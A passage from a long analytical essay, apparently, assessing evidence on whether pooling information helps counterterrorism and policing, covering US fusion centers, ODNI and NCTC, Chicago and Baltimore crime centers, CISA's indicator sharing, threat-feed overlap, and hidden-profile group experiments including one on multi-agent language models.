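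The main disputed case was Najibullah Zazi's 2009 plot against the New York subway. Janet Napolitano, the secretary of homeland security, said in 2010 that a fusion center near Denver played "the key role" in combining tips from the public with evidence gathered after his arrest. The Senate investigators found that the center had checked a few public databases and answered questions from the press. Colorado state troopers assigned to the center had made a crucial contribution, but they were also assigned to help the FBI, and the investigators concluded that they would have done the same work without the center.

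Both sides could therefore cite the same troopers as evidence. To assess prevention, the investigators rightly asked what would have happened without the center, but their answer was still a judgment about events that never took place. Troopers who already shared an office with federal officers may have responded faster. DHS offered no evidence of this, however, and Napolitano's account went well beyond what the record supported. The investigators reached a similar conclusion about the failed car bombing in Times Square in 2010.

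Local police gave more modest accounts. Michael Downing, who led counterterrorism at the Los Angeles Police Department, told the Los Angeles Times that there was "a lot of white noise" but "occasionally gold nuggets". He said one lead, about a man who had tried to recruit young Muslims at an Islamic center to kill "infidels", helped start an investigation. Downing did not know whether any such lead had resulted in a conviction.

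### What a finding of zero can show

The 610 drafts were a reasonable sample of one product, the reports that DHS sent to other federal agencies. They did not include conversations between officers or suspicious activity reports that went straight to the FBI. The investigators acknowledged that centers might help with ordinary crime and disasters, but did not try to measure that help. The drafts were also more than two years old when the subcommittee published its findings.

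The check on success stories is stronger evidence than the count of drafts, because DHS could choose its best examples from the whole history of the program. It offered four, and the investigators could not confirm that the centers' contributions were as important as DHS claimed, or that other agencies would not have done the same work.

Mueller thought the reporting was poor because there was almost nothing to report, a simpler explanation that both sides had missed. He had edited studies of the 50 cases of Islamist terrorism aimed at the United States since September 11. Most of the plotters struck him as incompetent, and in half the cases undercover operatives had been vital to developing the plot. He criticized the subcommittee for recommending better training and more intelligence reporters when its own results suggested the effort was hardly needed.

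A rough calculation shows how much the small number of plots limits the audit. Strom and colleagues counted 68 foiled plots from 1999 to 2009, an average of about seven every 13 months. If fusion centers had helped to foil one plot in ten, an auditor who examined seven foiled plots would still have a 48 percent chance of finding no contribution (0.9^7). If the centers had helped to foil half of all plots, that chance would be less than 1 percent. The subcommittee's result is therefore hard to reconcile with DHS's description of the centers as a centerpiece of counterterrorism, but it is compatible with an occasional useful contribution.

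Mueller's argument is limited because a government might reasonably pay for a network that does nothing in most years if it could stop one very large attack. But real plots are too rare to show that such a network works, so officials need another way to show it, such as a test with planted clues.

In *Devastating Senate Committee Report on Fusion Centers* (2012), the legal scholar Matthew Waxman worried that irrelevant reports were "clogging" the counterterrorism system. After 2001, officials came under pressure not to withhold anything, so they may have passed on too much. Waxman thought the government had perhaps put too much effort into collecting and sharing information, and too little into separating good information from bad. His diagnosis leaves more room for AI than Mueller's does, because software could sort many weak reports but could not find plots that did not exist.

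### Later reviews

In July 2013 the Republican majority staff of the House Homeland Security Committee published a more favorable report, based on visits to 32 fusion centers. They called the network a national asset but found that it was not working as cohesively as it should. According to FBI figures they cited, 176 suspicious activity reports from fusion centers led the FBI to open or strengthen an investigation in the four years to December 2012. Over the same period, 289 reported encounters with people on the terrorist watchlist added to existing FBI cases.

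These numbers do not contradict the Senate's, because they cover suspicious activity reports and watchlist encounters, which the Senate staff had not counted. They show that some material from the centers was useful to federal agents. But the number of investigations opened measures activity rather than results. Many terrorism investigations end when agents decide there is no threat, and the House staff did not report how many of the investigations had stopped an attack.

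Meanwhile, DHS's *2012 Fusion Center Assessment* collected data on each center's capabilities, such as whether it could receive, analyze and pass on threat information. State and local leaders could use the results to find weaknesses and justify grant requests. The average score rose from about 77 out of 100 in 2011 to about 92 in 2013. Centers that write down their procedures and train their staff probably work better, but a center could score well without ever having received a useful clue, and its managers had a financial reason to want a respectable score.

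In 2010, GAO advised DHS to measure the results that fusion centers achieved. A GAO review of suspicious activity reporting in March 2013 found that officials were still not measuring what difference the reports made to investigations. The next month, GAO reported that fusion centers, FBI units and drug intelligence centers overlapped in eight cities, with 91 instances of overlap in analysis alone. Some overlap is useful if it gives officials a second opinion, but the auditors also saw a risk that it would waste money and confuse the police who received the products. GAO's 2014 review credited DHS with better assessments of the centers but found that DHS still could not account accurately for the federal money the centers received.

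In March 2017, the inspectors general for the intelligence agencies, DHS and the Justice Department published a joint review. They found that agencies were committed to sharing counterterrorism information but needed to coordinate better. Fusion centers were unsure how much federal money they would get, so they concentrated on maintaining existing operations. Some local staff still had trouble accessing classified systems.

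In 2011, after a warning from Russia, the FBI's task force in Boston looked into Tamerlan Tsarnaev and closed the case. He and his brother bombed the Boston Marathon in April 2013. Massachusetts had two fusion centers, but the city's police commissioner, Edward Davis, testified that nobody had told his department about the warning or the FBI's inquiry. Boston officers worked on the task force, but the information did not reach their commanders. Even with it, Boston police might not have found more than the FBI did.

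Before the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, fusion centers performed better. The *Washington Post* reported that analysts at the center in Washington, D.C., saw growing signs of violence, and that officials from centers across the country compared notes on a call two days before the attack. Many had noticed the same date and place. But the DHS inspector general found in 2022 that the department's intelligence office did not publish an intelligence product about the threat until after the attack. GAO concluded in 2023 that several federal agencies had identified threats without fully processing or sharing them.

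Before the attack on the Capitol, pooling information helped local analysts recognize the danger. This is some of the best evidence that a network of local centers can detect a threat. Pooling did not prevent the attack, because the national office did not issue a formal warning based on that information and the agencies protecting the building did not prepare adequately.

### Misuse of the network

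Officers assigned to report threats in places with few terrorists may start reporting people who have done nothing wrong. One draft report in the Senate sample flagged a Muslim community group's list of ten recommended books because four of them were by people in TIDE, the NCTC's terrorist database. A DHS reviewer stopped the report because the Constitution protects such writings unless they show planning or advocate crime. Other officers reported on Americans who spoke at mosques or talked to Muslim groups about parenting.

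Headquarters kept most of these reports from going out, but it could only stop the ones it saw. Dansky pointed out that there was no way to know how many similar reports the centers had circulated locally. In 2009 Missouri's center sent police a document on militias that associated them with supporters of Ron Paul and minor parties. The state withdrew it after a public outcry.

The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, has long criticized the network. For *National Security and Local Police* (2013), Michael Price surveyed 16 large police departments, 19 fusion centers and 14 task forces. He found inconsistent rules about what information officers could collect and keep, and little independent oversight. In *Ending Fusion Center Abuses* (2022), Michael German and two colleagues argued that the centers had repeatedly monitored protesters and minority communities, and called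 for much stronger federal supervision.

Outsiders got an unusually full view of the centers' work in June 2020, when hackers stole about 269 gigabytes of files from a Texas company that ran websites for fusion centers and police. The files came from more than 200 organizations and included reports on the protests that followed the murder of George Floyd. Each center had kept its own site, but many had hired the same company, which unintentionally created a single point of failure and let one break-in expose all of them.

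The latest dispute is over whether the network is being deliberately used against political opponents. In September 2025, President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-7, directing the Joint Terrorism Task Forces to investigate organized political violence. It linked such violence to views including "anti-capitalism" and "extremism on migration, race, and gender". The White House presented the memorandum as a response to a series of attacks, including the killing of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk that month. In *Co-opting Local Police to Suppress Dissent*, a Brennan Center analysis, Patel (2026) argued that a presidential order had turned the post-2001 system of federal, state and local police cooperation against the administration's opponents.

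Patel's claim and the official one are partly about motive, which is hard to establish from outside. Better evidence would be what share of these investigations began with a report of a crime or a threat, and what share began with someone's opinions or affiliations. The dispute also matters for the design of a national system. The federal government can set priorities for the whole network at once, and a local officer may not know why federal officials want a particular report. But states own the fusion centers, so a governor can refuse to let them collect some kinds of information, a check that a single national system would remove.

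### The record of ODNI and the NCTC

ODNI and the NCTC are harder to audit than fusion centers because most of their work is classified. GAO put the sharing of terrorism information on its list of government programs at high risk of failure in 2005 and removed it in 2017. By then the agencies had leaders in charge of sharing, a plan, the staff to carry it out and a way to track progress. GAO's decision is good evidence that the government had repaired much of the process, though it did not require anyone to show that sharing had stopped an attack.

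The NCTC's most measurable product is TIDE, which had grown to about 1.1 million people by December 2013. A single list improves on the mismatched watchlists of 2001, but its size is little evidence of its accuracy. The center had entered the Flight 253 bomber in TIDE without recognizing the danger. Tsarnaev was in TIDE too, under a variant spelling of his name and with uncertain dates of birth. Inspectors general who reviewed the Boston case in 2014 concluded that the agencies had generally shared information and followed procedures, but identified some steps the FBI could have taken and did not.

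The NCTC has had more trouble with planning across agencies, the job the 9/11 Commission considered most neglected. The Project on National Security Reform, a nonpartisan research group, studied the center's planning staff in 2010. It found that they were responsible for coordinating the whole government's counterterrorism effort but had only the "authority on paper" that the commissioners had feared, with little power over other departments' budgets or operations.

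The director of national intelligence had a similar problem. In 2009 Dennis Blair, who then held the post, claimed the right to choose the senior American intelligence representative in each foreign country, a role that had always gone to the CIA's station chief. Leon Panetta, who ran the CIA, told his staff to ignore the instruction, and the White House sided with the CIA. Blair left office in May 2010. His defeat showed other agencies that they could resist the director and win. It did not necessarily make the country less safe, and the CIA had a reasonable argument that foreign services needed one American contact.

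Former intelligence officials interviewed for *25 years after 9/11, spy agencies face old lessons and new threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) described a country better able to disrupt terrorist plots but still struggling with the drawbacks. They are well placed to compare the periods before and after the attacks because they can see cases that outsiders can't, but they also helped run the system they were judging. The government took many other measures after 2001, such as locking cockpit doors, hiring more FBI agents and attacking al Qaeda abroad, so an improvement in safety would not show how much ODNI or the NCTC contributed.

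### Cuts and conflict in 2025 and 2026

The Trump administration has since reversed part of the expansion. In July 2025, news organizations reported that DHS planned to cut its intelligence office, which supports fusion centers, from about 1,000 employees to 275. Police associations protested, and the department paused the plan. Their protest suggests that local police valued the federal connection, although they were also defending a service that cost them little.

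In August 2025 the director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced that she would cut ODNI's staff by more than 40 percent and save over $700 million a year. She called the office "bloated and inefficient". Some Republicans in Congress wanted to go further, and Senator Tom Cotton had proposed a limit of 650 employees. They thought ODNI had become another layer of bureaucracy, when Congress had meant it to be a small coordinating staff. A further 30 percent cut followed in July 2026, after Gabbard had resigned.

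Relations between ODNI and the CIA had also broken down. In a November Reuters report, *US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say* (Banco and Landay, 2026), eight current and former officials and people briefed on the matter said that sharing with Congress and across the government had slowed during Trump's second term and had sometimes stopped. The conflict began when Gabbard's office revoked the security clearances of current and former intelligence officials. The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, had to step in several times.

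In 2025 the CIA stopped co-writing assessments with the National Intelligence Council, the group inside ODNI that combines the views of the country's 18 intelligence agencies. The council had relied heavily on the CIA for analysis of subjects such as Iran and Russia. It had also lost staff, and its output slowed. Five current and former officials told Banco and Landay that none of the council's assessments had focused on the war in Iran.

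The CIA still gave the council intelligence and worked with it on some reports, but its own analysts concentrated on separate assessments. The agencies continued to share much of their data but reached fewer judgments together. A database would not fix that, because the CIA no longer wanted to write with ODNI.

The same reporting illustrates a risk of central distribution: one office can cut off a whole class of readers. Gabbard's office briefly stopped sending intelligence reports to members of Congress and their staff after the US attack on Iran in June 2025, and again after the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026. Her team had accused lawmakers of leaking. The office also stopped briefing Congress on election threats in 2025. Jay Clayton, who became director in August 2026, has resumed those briefings.

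Officials dispute how bad the situation is. A CIA spokeswoman told Reuters that the agency "participates fully" in producing assessments through the council and the president's daily briefing. An ODNI official said the number of assessments was close to its historical trend. An intelligence official quoted by Banco and Landay said the CIA had begun co-writing some assessments again in recent months. Tensions have eased since Gabbard left, though two officials said problems remained.

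Some former officials compared the disruption to the failures before September 11. The comparison is a reasonable warning, but the evidence that the disruption reduced safety is weak. Nobody in the report identified a plot the agencies had missed or a warning that came too late. The clearest decline was in broad assessments of countries such as Iran. These assessments help a president decide on policy but seldom reveal a particular terrorist's plans. Many of the sources were anonymous, and some of the former officials had reason to resent the administration.

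Officials said that some analysts now avoid writing assessments that contradict the White House, for fear of retaliation. This fear arose around the same time as the staff cuts and the quarrel between the agencies, so any of the three could be the cause if the president gets a misleading picture of Iran. Analysts in fully integrated agencies could have the same fear, and its effects might be worse there, because a single office would write the only assessment.

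An inspector general with access to both agencies' message logs could compare how long an urgent warning took to get from the CIA to the FBI before the cuts with how long it takes now. This would be more useful than counting attacks since 2025, because attacks are too rare and have too many causes to show the effect of the cuts.

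## Measured effects of pooled data in policing and cybersecurity

Terrorism is too rare for a reliable before-and-after test of a reform. Strom and colleagues counted 18 plots against US targets that went ahead from 1999 to 2009, or about eight every five years. At that rate, four or fewer attacks would occur in a five-year period about 10 percent of the time by chance, so a drop from eight attacks to four after a government pooled its files could be luck. Even a real decline might come from other measures the government took at the same time.

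Ordinary crime gives researchers much more to count. The average Chicago police district recorded about 295 violent crimes a month, or about 3,500 a year, from 2013 to 2019, according to Arietti's *Do real-time crime centers improve case clearance?* (2023). If crimes occurred independently, chance would typically move the yearly total by about 60, or less than 2 percent, so a 10 percent fall would stand out. Crime also varies with the weather, the economy and gang disputes, but if a city introduces a new system in some districts before others, researchers can compare them.

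Even in Chicago, this method does not work for the rarest crimes. Arietti tried to analyze homicides and gun crimes separately, but some districts had months with none, which her model could not handle.

### Chicago's crime centers

A real-time crime center brings live camera video, emergency calls, gunshot sensors and police records into one room. Its staff can direct officers to a crime in progress and help detectives afterward. The United States had as many as 143 of these centers by 2023, up from about 80 in 2020. Few have been studied closely. When Kimberly Przeszlowski and colleagues surveyed 44 police agencies that had a center, fewer than half said they had documented its effects.

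Most cities have one center for the whole police force. Chicago began putting small centers in individual districts in early 2017, and 20 of its 23 districts had one by 2019. The rooms and equipment cost about $10.6 million, plus $600,000 a year.

RAND's 2019 evaluation of these centers used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in crime in districts with a center to the change over the same months in districts without one. If robberies fell by 20 percent in the first group and 8 percent in the second, researchers would attribute the 12-percentage-point difference to the centers. RAND's estimates of the reduction in crime ranged from 3 to 17 percent, according to Arietti.

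These estimates are less certain because of how Chicago introduced the centers. The city gave priority to districts with the most gun violence and the largest recent increases, just after homicides rose 60 percent in 2016. Crime often falls after such a spike, even without a new center.

Kapustin, Neumann and Ludwig (2022) objected in *Policing and Management* that, because the centers opened at different times, the method partly compares districts that have just received a center with districts that already had one. If the older centers are losing their effect, crime rises again in their districts, and the new centers look more effective than they are.

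Kapustin and colleagues instead built comparison groups from smaller patrol areas and checked how well each method matched crime before the centers opened. They estimated that shootings and violent felonies fell by 32 percent in the first month and 21 percent over the first three months. Arrests, stops and uses of force did not change detectably. The effect on gun violence seemed to fade after three months.

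The researchers disclosed a possible conflict of interest, since their institute, the University of Chicago Crime Lab, had provided analysts for the centers. Their result is more credible because the effect faded, which a team with a stake in the centers would hardly have wanted to find. They took the fading as a sign that better management is hard to sustain, but offenders may instead have learned to avoid the cameras.

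### Was it the data or the management?

The Chicago centers gave district commanders more cameras and other technology, a crime analyst, and a better routine for daily planning all at once. Kapustin and colleagues treated the whole package as a change in management, and their results cannot separate the effect of joining the data from the effect of meeting every day to discuss it.

HunchLab, a tool in the centers that predicts where crime is likely, allowed a cleaner test. It marked small areas on a map for extra patrols and selected partly at random which high-crime areas to show on each shift, so the researchers could measure how much the map changed where officers went. Officers spent noticeably more time in the marked areas in some districts, but their patrols stayed largely the same in others.

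Districts with the same tool used it to different degrees. Kapustin and colleagues found no clear evidence that commanders ignored the map because they knew extra patrols would do little good in their districts, although the estimates were noisy. They also cite a 2010 study by Luis Garicano and Paul Heaton, who found that, on average, police spending on information technology had no detectable effect on crime. Garicano and Heaton saw signs that technology worked better in departments that regularly questioned commanders about their crime figures.

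These findings fit the Flight 253 case, in which analysts had access to the reports but did not connect them. They also support modest integration. Each Chicago center served about 125,000 people on average and worked for a local commander, so its success would not show that a single citywide or national center would work as well.

### Solving cases in Chicago and Miami

Arietti tested whether the Chicago centers helped police clear cases, which usually means arresting and charging someone. She compared district-months with a center to district-months without one over seven years. Clearance rates rose by a relative 5 percent for violent crime and 12 percent for property crime. Chicago police cleared about 40 percent of violent crimes over the period, so a 5 percent increase would raise that to 42 percent, or about six more solved cases per district each month. Her standard errors imply a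 range of roughly 1 to 9 percent for violent crime and 4 to 20 percent for property crime.

The results are less robust than Arietti says. Police can also clear a case "by exception" when they know who committed the crime but cannot make an arrest, for example because the suspect has died. Almost half of the cleared violent cases were cleared this way. When Arietti excluded exceptional clearances, the effects on violent and property crime were no longer statistically significant, though the effect on all crime combined was similar. The effect on violent crime also lost significance when she dropped one of two closely related measures of neighborhood conditions.

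The effect in Miami looks much larger. Rob Guerette and Przeszlowski compared 648 violent crimes that received help from the city's center with a random sample of cases that did not. In 2023 they reported that the assisted cases had 66 percent higher odds of being cleared, after adjusting for neighborhood, crime type and case features. Police did not solve the assisted cases significantly faster.

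Odds are easy to mistake for probabilities. If police clear 40 percent of unassisted cases, the odds are 40 to 60. Raising those odds by 66 percent gives a clearance rate of about 53 percent. SoundThinking, a company that sells gunshot detection systems to police, advertised the Miami finding as a "66% higher likelihood of clearance", which in this example would mean a rate of about 66 percent.

Even the correct figure may overstate the center's effect. The cases that receive help may be the ones with a nearby camera or a promising lead, and detectives might have solved many of them anyway. Arietti's estimate avoids this problem because she counted every case in a district, including those the center did not assist.

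### Baltimore's opposite result

Baltimore copied Chicago's model in 2018. *The relationship between crime information centers and crime* (Lawrence, Peterson and March, 2025) used ten years of data to study four of Baltimore's district centers, comparing the areas they served with a weighted mix of similar areas elsewhere in the city. Results varied by district, but the centers were generally associated with more recorded crime, especially crimes against people and crimes outdoors.

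Lawrence and colleagues think the centers probably helped police detect and record crimes that people would not otherwise have reported. This is plausible, since outdoor crimes are the ones cameras can record. But they offered this explanation after seeing the results, and a center that did nothing to prevent crime could show the same increase.

The estimates are also uncertain. mlsynth's *MicroSynth*, the documentation for a statistical software package, describes a re-run of 28 of the study's 32 models. The re-run reproduced the quantities that the data could determine, but the estimate of what would have happened without the centers was "under-identified", meaning that the data were compatible with more than one answer.

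Recorded crime is a poor measure for any system that helps police see more crime, and counts of terrorism investigations have the same weakness. Hospital admissions for gunshot wounds would be a better measure than recorded crime, because cameras do not affect how hospitals count the wounded.

### Automated Indicator Sharing

The US government has tried to pool warnings about cyberattacks on a large scale. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of DHS, runs Automated Indicator Sharing, a free and voluntary service launched in 2016. An indicator is a technical trace of an attack, such as the internet address it came from or the digital fingerprint of a malicious file. If a bank detects an attack and shares the address, other participants' computers can block that address within minutes.

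The figures in the table come from *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025), a review by the DHS inspector general. The totals include a smaller category of shared defensive measures.

| Year | Participants | Indicators shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 268 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
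| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

Two contributors account for most of the recent swings in the number of shared indicators. The total fell sharply in 2022 because a federal agency that had shared about 9 million indicators stopped taking part. It recovered in 2024 after a private cybersecurity platform joined and supplied 83 percent of the collection for federal agencies and 89 percent of the public collection.

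The 2024 total also adds the collections together. The platform contributed more than 4 million indicators to each, and these were probably mostly the same ones counted twice. Without the platform, the total would have been about 1.5 million, so most of the apparent tenfold growth in sharing came from one company connecting its system.

High volume did not guarantee useful warnings either. A review of 2019 and 2020, when participation was near its peak, found that the information was not always good enough to identify and stop threats, according to Inside Cybersecurity's *DHS Inspector General cites unresolved problems in info-sharing system*. By the time of the latest review, CISA officials said users had more trouble sorting the indicators than coping with their number. A hospital, for example, needs to know which of a million entries concern hospitals, and its security devices may have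 room for only some of them. Some users ignored uncategorized entries. CISA has since added a score to each indicator so users can filter out likely false alarms.

Federal agencies also limited what they shared. Some would share only with other agencies, some did not want to spend staff time preparing material for outsiders, and others thought they had nothing unique to add.

In 2023 CISA shared 2,315 classified indicators and defensive measures with a small number of companies that run critical infrastructure. It shared none in 2024, having concluded that any likely successes did not justify the spending on technology and staff.

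The inspector general's team asked 135 participants what they thought of the program. Only ten replied, all private organizations. Those ten called the service useful, but organizations that had stopped paying attention to it were probably less likely to answer.

As with fusion centers, the auditors could count what went into the system but not what it prevented. In cybersecurity, researchers could test for prevention by comparing break-ins at organizations that used the indicators with break-ins at similar organizations that did not. Attacks are common enough to give an answer within a year or two. The program costs about $1 million a month to run, so such a study would be a reasonable expense.

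### Why threat feeds barely overlap

Many companies also buy indicators from commercial vendors. *A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) compared two leading vendors with each other and with four large free feeds, and found almost no overlap. Even for the 22 groups of attackers that both vendors claimed to track, the average overlap between their indicators was only 2.5 to 4 percent. When both vendors listed the same indicator, one had it about a month before the other on average.

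When two vendors' feeds overlap little, pooling gives each vendor indicators it lacked. But low overlap has several possible causes, and pooling helps much more in some cases than in others. Suppose two feeds each list 1,000 indicators and share 40 of them, an overlap of 4 percent. The table shows three situations that would produce these numbers.

| Why the overlap is low | One feed alone | Both feeds together |
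|---|---|---|
| The feeds watch different victims and between them see everything | Finds 1,000 of 1,960 threats | Finds all 1,960 |
| Each feed catches a small random share of a huge number of threats | Finds 1,000 of 25,000 threats | Finds 1,960 of 25,000 |
| Most entries are wrong, and the feeds make different mistakes | Finds 50 of 60 threats, with 950 false alarms | Finds all 60, with 1,900 false alarms |

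In the second case, pooling nearly doubles the number of threats defenders can see, but they still miss 92 percent of them. The figure of 25,000 comes from a method that biologists use to estimate animal populations. If a feed that lists 1,000 threats contains 4 percent of the other feed's entries, it probably contains about 4 percent of all threats, which puts the total at about 25,000. The calculation works only if the entries are correct and the two feeds find threats independently.

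*Commercial threat intelligence*, a plain-language summary of the vendor study, reports an overlap of at most 13 percent across all the vendors' data. It favors the second explanation, that vendors see very few of the threats they claim to track. Overlap figures alone cannot rule out the other explanations, so a buyer would have to check a sample of entries against confirmed attacks to tell them apart.

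Bouwman and colleagues interviewed 14 security professionals who used paid threat intelligence feeds and found that they mostly judged the feeds informally, without the measures researchers have proposed. The month's delay between two vendors listing the same indicator is better evidence for pooling, because an indicator on both lists is less likely to be a mistake, and sharing it sooner could give some customers several weeks of extra protection.

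### The 2015 information-sharing law

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is meant to encourage companies to share threat indicators with the government and each other by shielding them from some lawsuits, including antitrust claims. It expired at the end of September 2025, and Congress has since revived it only for short periods. The latest extension runs to December 11, 2026, according to DiMolfetta's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026).

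The House version of the annual defense bill would renew the information-sharing law for ten years, but the Senate version would not. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, will accept a long renewal only with new limits on government pressure over online speech. On November 1, 35 business groups urged Congress to adopt the House text, arguing that AI now lets attackers exploit software flaws so quickly that defenders must share information faster (Starks (2026), in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*).

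The law's lapses are a rough test of how much it matters. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat intelligence, said he had not seen "too much change" in sharing, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). He thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organizations from starting. His view deserves some weight because he supports renewal and so had a reason to describe more damage. But companies could reasonably expect Congress to restore the protections, so a permanent repeal might have a larger effect.

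### What carries over to rare threats

The policing results mostly concern crimes that have already happened. A robbery leaves a victim, a place and a time, so staff at a crime center know which camera to check. An analyst trying to prevent a terrorist attack has none of these. The 5 percent improvement in solving violent crimes that Arietti found therefore gives no basis for predicting 5 percent fewer attacks.

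Police and network defenders can also learn from their mistakes. If an analyst names the wrong suspect from a blurry video, detectives will often find out within weeks. If a company blocks a harmless website, customers complain the same day. After a few hundred such cases, the people running the system know which kinds of matches to trust and can adjust the system accordingly.

Counterterrorism analysts rarely get this feedback. Suppose a pooled system flags the buyer of the retired water company van, but agents question him and find nothing. He may be a plumber who wanted a cheap van, or he may have been planning an attack and given up after the visit. The file looks the same either way, so neither an analyst nor a program can learn much from it.

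Terrorists change their methods, which makes the shortage of past examples worse. Burglars and hackers do too, but they attack so often that defenders soon see the new methods. A terrorist group may attempt an attack only once in several years, so the first recorded example of a new method could be the attack itself.

A government could still borrow the research design by giving a record-matching tool to randomly chosen offices first, much as HunchLab showed randomly chosen areas to patrol officers, and comparing how often analysts followed up its matches. For fraud, smuggling and other common crimes, investigators would also learn how many matches were correct. The experiment would show whether officials use pooled data, but not how many terrorist attacks the tool prevents.

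## Experiments on groups that hold scattered clues

Nobody knows every clue that existed before a real attack, so field studies cannot show how often analysts would have found the answer if they had pooled what they knew. Psychologists avoid this problem by inventing cases, called hidden profiles. They write the clues, fix the right answer and divide the clues among a group so that no member can find the answer alone. Researchers have tested people with hidden profiles for forty years and, more recently, AI agents.

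### The evacuation problem

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) introduces HiddenBench, a collection of 65 hidden profiles for testing AI agents. In a typical one, heavy rain threatens a village, and four community leaders must agree on where to send everyone. All four know the same seven facts, and each also knows one fact that the others do not.

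| Destination | What all four leaders know | What only one leader knows |
|---|---|---|
| West City | A bridge leads there.<br>Its hotels are ready with supplies. | **Leader 1:** The river is just below the bridge.<br>**Leader 2:** A dam upstream is about to release water. |
| East Town | A tunnel leads there.<br>It offers shelter and volunteers. | **Leader 3:** A supply truck was heading for the tunnel.<br>**Leader 4:** A massive fire has blocked the truck. |
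| North Hill | A driveway and walking trails lead there.<br>Its school is usable but lacks privacy.<br>A mudslide blocks the trails. | Nothing |

North Hill looks like the worst choice from the seven shared facts alone. The four private facts show that the bridge is about to flood and a fire is blocking the tunnel route, so the driveway to North Hill is the only safe way out.

None of the private facts is enough on its own. A leader who knows the river is high has no reason to rule out the bridge without also knowing about the dam. The stolen uniforms and the retired water company van also have to be considered together. The leaders do not know that their information differs, so they have no particular reason to ask what the others have heard.

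### Why private facts stay private

The design comes from *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985), in which groups of four students chose the best of three candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight good points, while B and C had four each. In some groups, every member read the full profiles. In the others, each member saw only two of A's good points but all four of his bad ones. Between them, the four members still had the complete profiles.

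Of the 18 groups with full profiles, 83 percent chose A. Only 18 percent of the 38 groups with divided profiles did so, even though the experimenters had warned everyone that other members might have different information. In one version, discussion raised support for B from 61 to 75 percent. Seven groups with divided profiles chose A, but each included at least two people who had preferred A from the start. *Dissent and Group Decision Quality* (2006), a working paper on later research, lists seven studies that replicated the main result.

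Stasser and Titus explained groups' focus on shared facts partly by chance. Suppose each member of a four-person group has a 30 percent chance of mentioning any fact he knows. A fact known to one member comes up 30 percent of the time, while a fact known to all four comes up 76 percent of the time (1 − 0.7⁴), because any of them might mention it. In a group of eight, the shared fact comes up 94 percent of the time and the private one still only 30 percent. People also tend to mention facts that support the option they already prefer, and the shared facts have shaped that preference.

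In 2012, Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined the results of 65 hidden-profile studies. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* summarizes their results, reporting that groups with divided facts were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups in which everyone knew everything. This figure probably refers to odds, since groups with divided facts often succeed more than an eighth of the time. If fully informed groups succeed 80 percent of the time, odds one-eighth as good give a success rate of about 33 percent. The same summary reports that larger groups talk longer and spend more of that time on shared facts, which is consistent with the arithmetic above.

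Lu and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.56 between how much private information a group pooled and how well it decided, as Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues (2021) report in *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’*. The share of the discussion that concerned private information correlated less strongly with decision quality, at 0.25. In *Information pooling*, Winquist and Larson (1998) found that only the amount of private information discussed affected the quality of decisions. Repeating shared information is therefore fairly harmless in itself, provided that the private information also comes out.

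Groups can fail to pool what their members know even without secrecy or rivalry. In *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, experimenters gave all members the same preferences and paid them for good decisions, but most groups still chose the worse option. The inquiries into September 11 disagreed about whether CIA officers had been reluctant to share information or badly managed. These experiments suggest that some information would have gone unshared even if the officers had been willing and well managed.

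### When people have the facts and still choose wrongly

In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt gave people partial information about job candidates and then a transcript of a discussion in which every fact came out. Even with all the facts, readers hardly ever found the best candidate. People tend to give more weight to facts that fit their first choice. Nicholson and colleagues cite a calculation that this bias would cause almost half of all groups to fail even if they exchanged everything they knew.

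The order of discussion also matters. In an experiment that Nicholson and colleagues describe, 40 percent of groups that exchanged facts before stating their preferences found the right answer, compared with 7 percent of groups that began with preferences. Agencies that send each other only finished assessments are doing something close to beginning with preferences. If the result carries over, analysts from different agencies should compare raw reports before anyone interprets them.

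Real disagreement at the start seems to help groups. In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues studied 135 groups of three and found that groups hardly ever solved the problem when all their members began by favoring the same wrong option, and did better when they began divided. Stasser and Titus did not find this effect when they looked for it in 1985, so it may depend on the task.

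Assigning group members to disagree has had mixed results. In one experiment cited by Nicholson and colleagues, each member had to argue for a different candidate. Members shared more private facts, but the decisions were no better. In another, appointing a devil's advocate improved decisions but caused more personal friction.

### A terrorist plot as a puzzle

Shore, Bernstein and Lazer (2014), in *Facts and Figuring*, used a task much closer to counterterrorism. They adapted ELICIT, a US Defense Department computer game in which players piece together clues to predict who will carry out a terrorist attack, what the target is, and where and when it will happen. The experiment had 417 participants, who played in networks of 16. Players could search for clues by keyword, send them to their neighbors in the network, record their own theories and look at their neighbors' theories. There were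 too many clues for one player to find in the time allowed.

The researchers compared four networks. The most tightly clustered was the "caveman" network, in which players belonged to four groups of four and almost everyone's contacts also knew each other. The hierarchical network also had four tight groups but connected them through a center. The other two networks were less clustered.

Clustering helped players gather facts. Players in tight groups could see what their neighbors had already found, so they repeated fewer searches. But they also looked at and copied their neighbors' theories more often, so the clustered networks produced fewer distinct theories. Players who received more information also copied more.

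The two clustered networks solved the most problems overall, so in this game the better search for facts outweighed the loss of theories. The balance could easily be different elsewhere, because each ELICIT problem has a definite solution and more clues bring players closer to it. Before the Iraq war, analysts had plenty of reports but too few competing explanations of them, and tighter connections might have left them with even fewer.

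Tight local groups seem to have mattered more than a center. Advocates of centralization could cite the hierarchy's success, but the caveman network, which had no center, was also among the best. One of the looser networks was more centralized than the caveman network and did worse. None of the networks gave one person all the clues, so the experiment did not test a central analyst.

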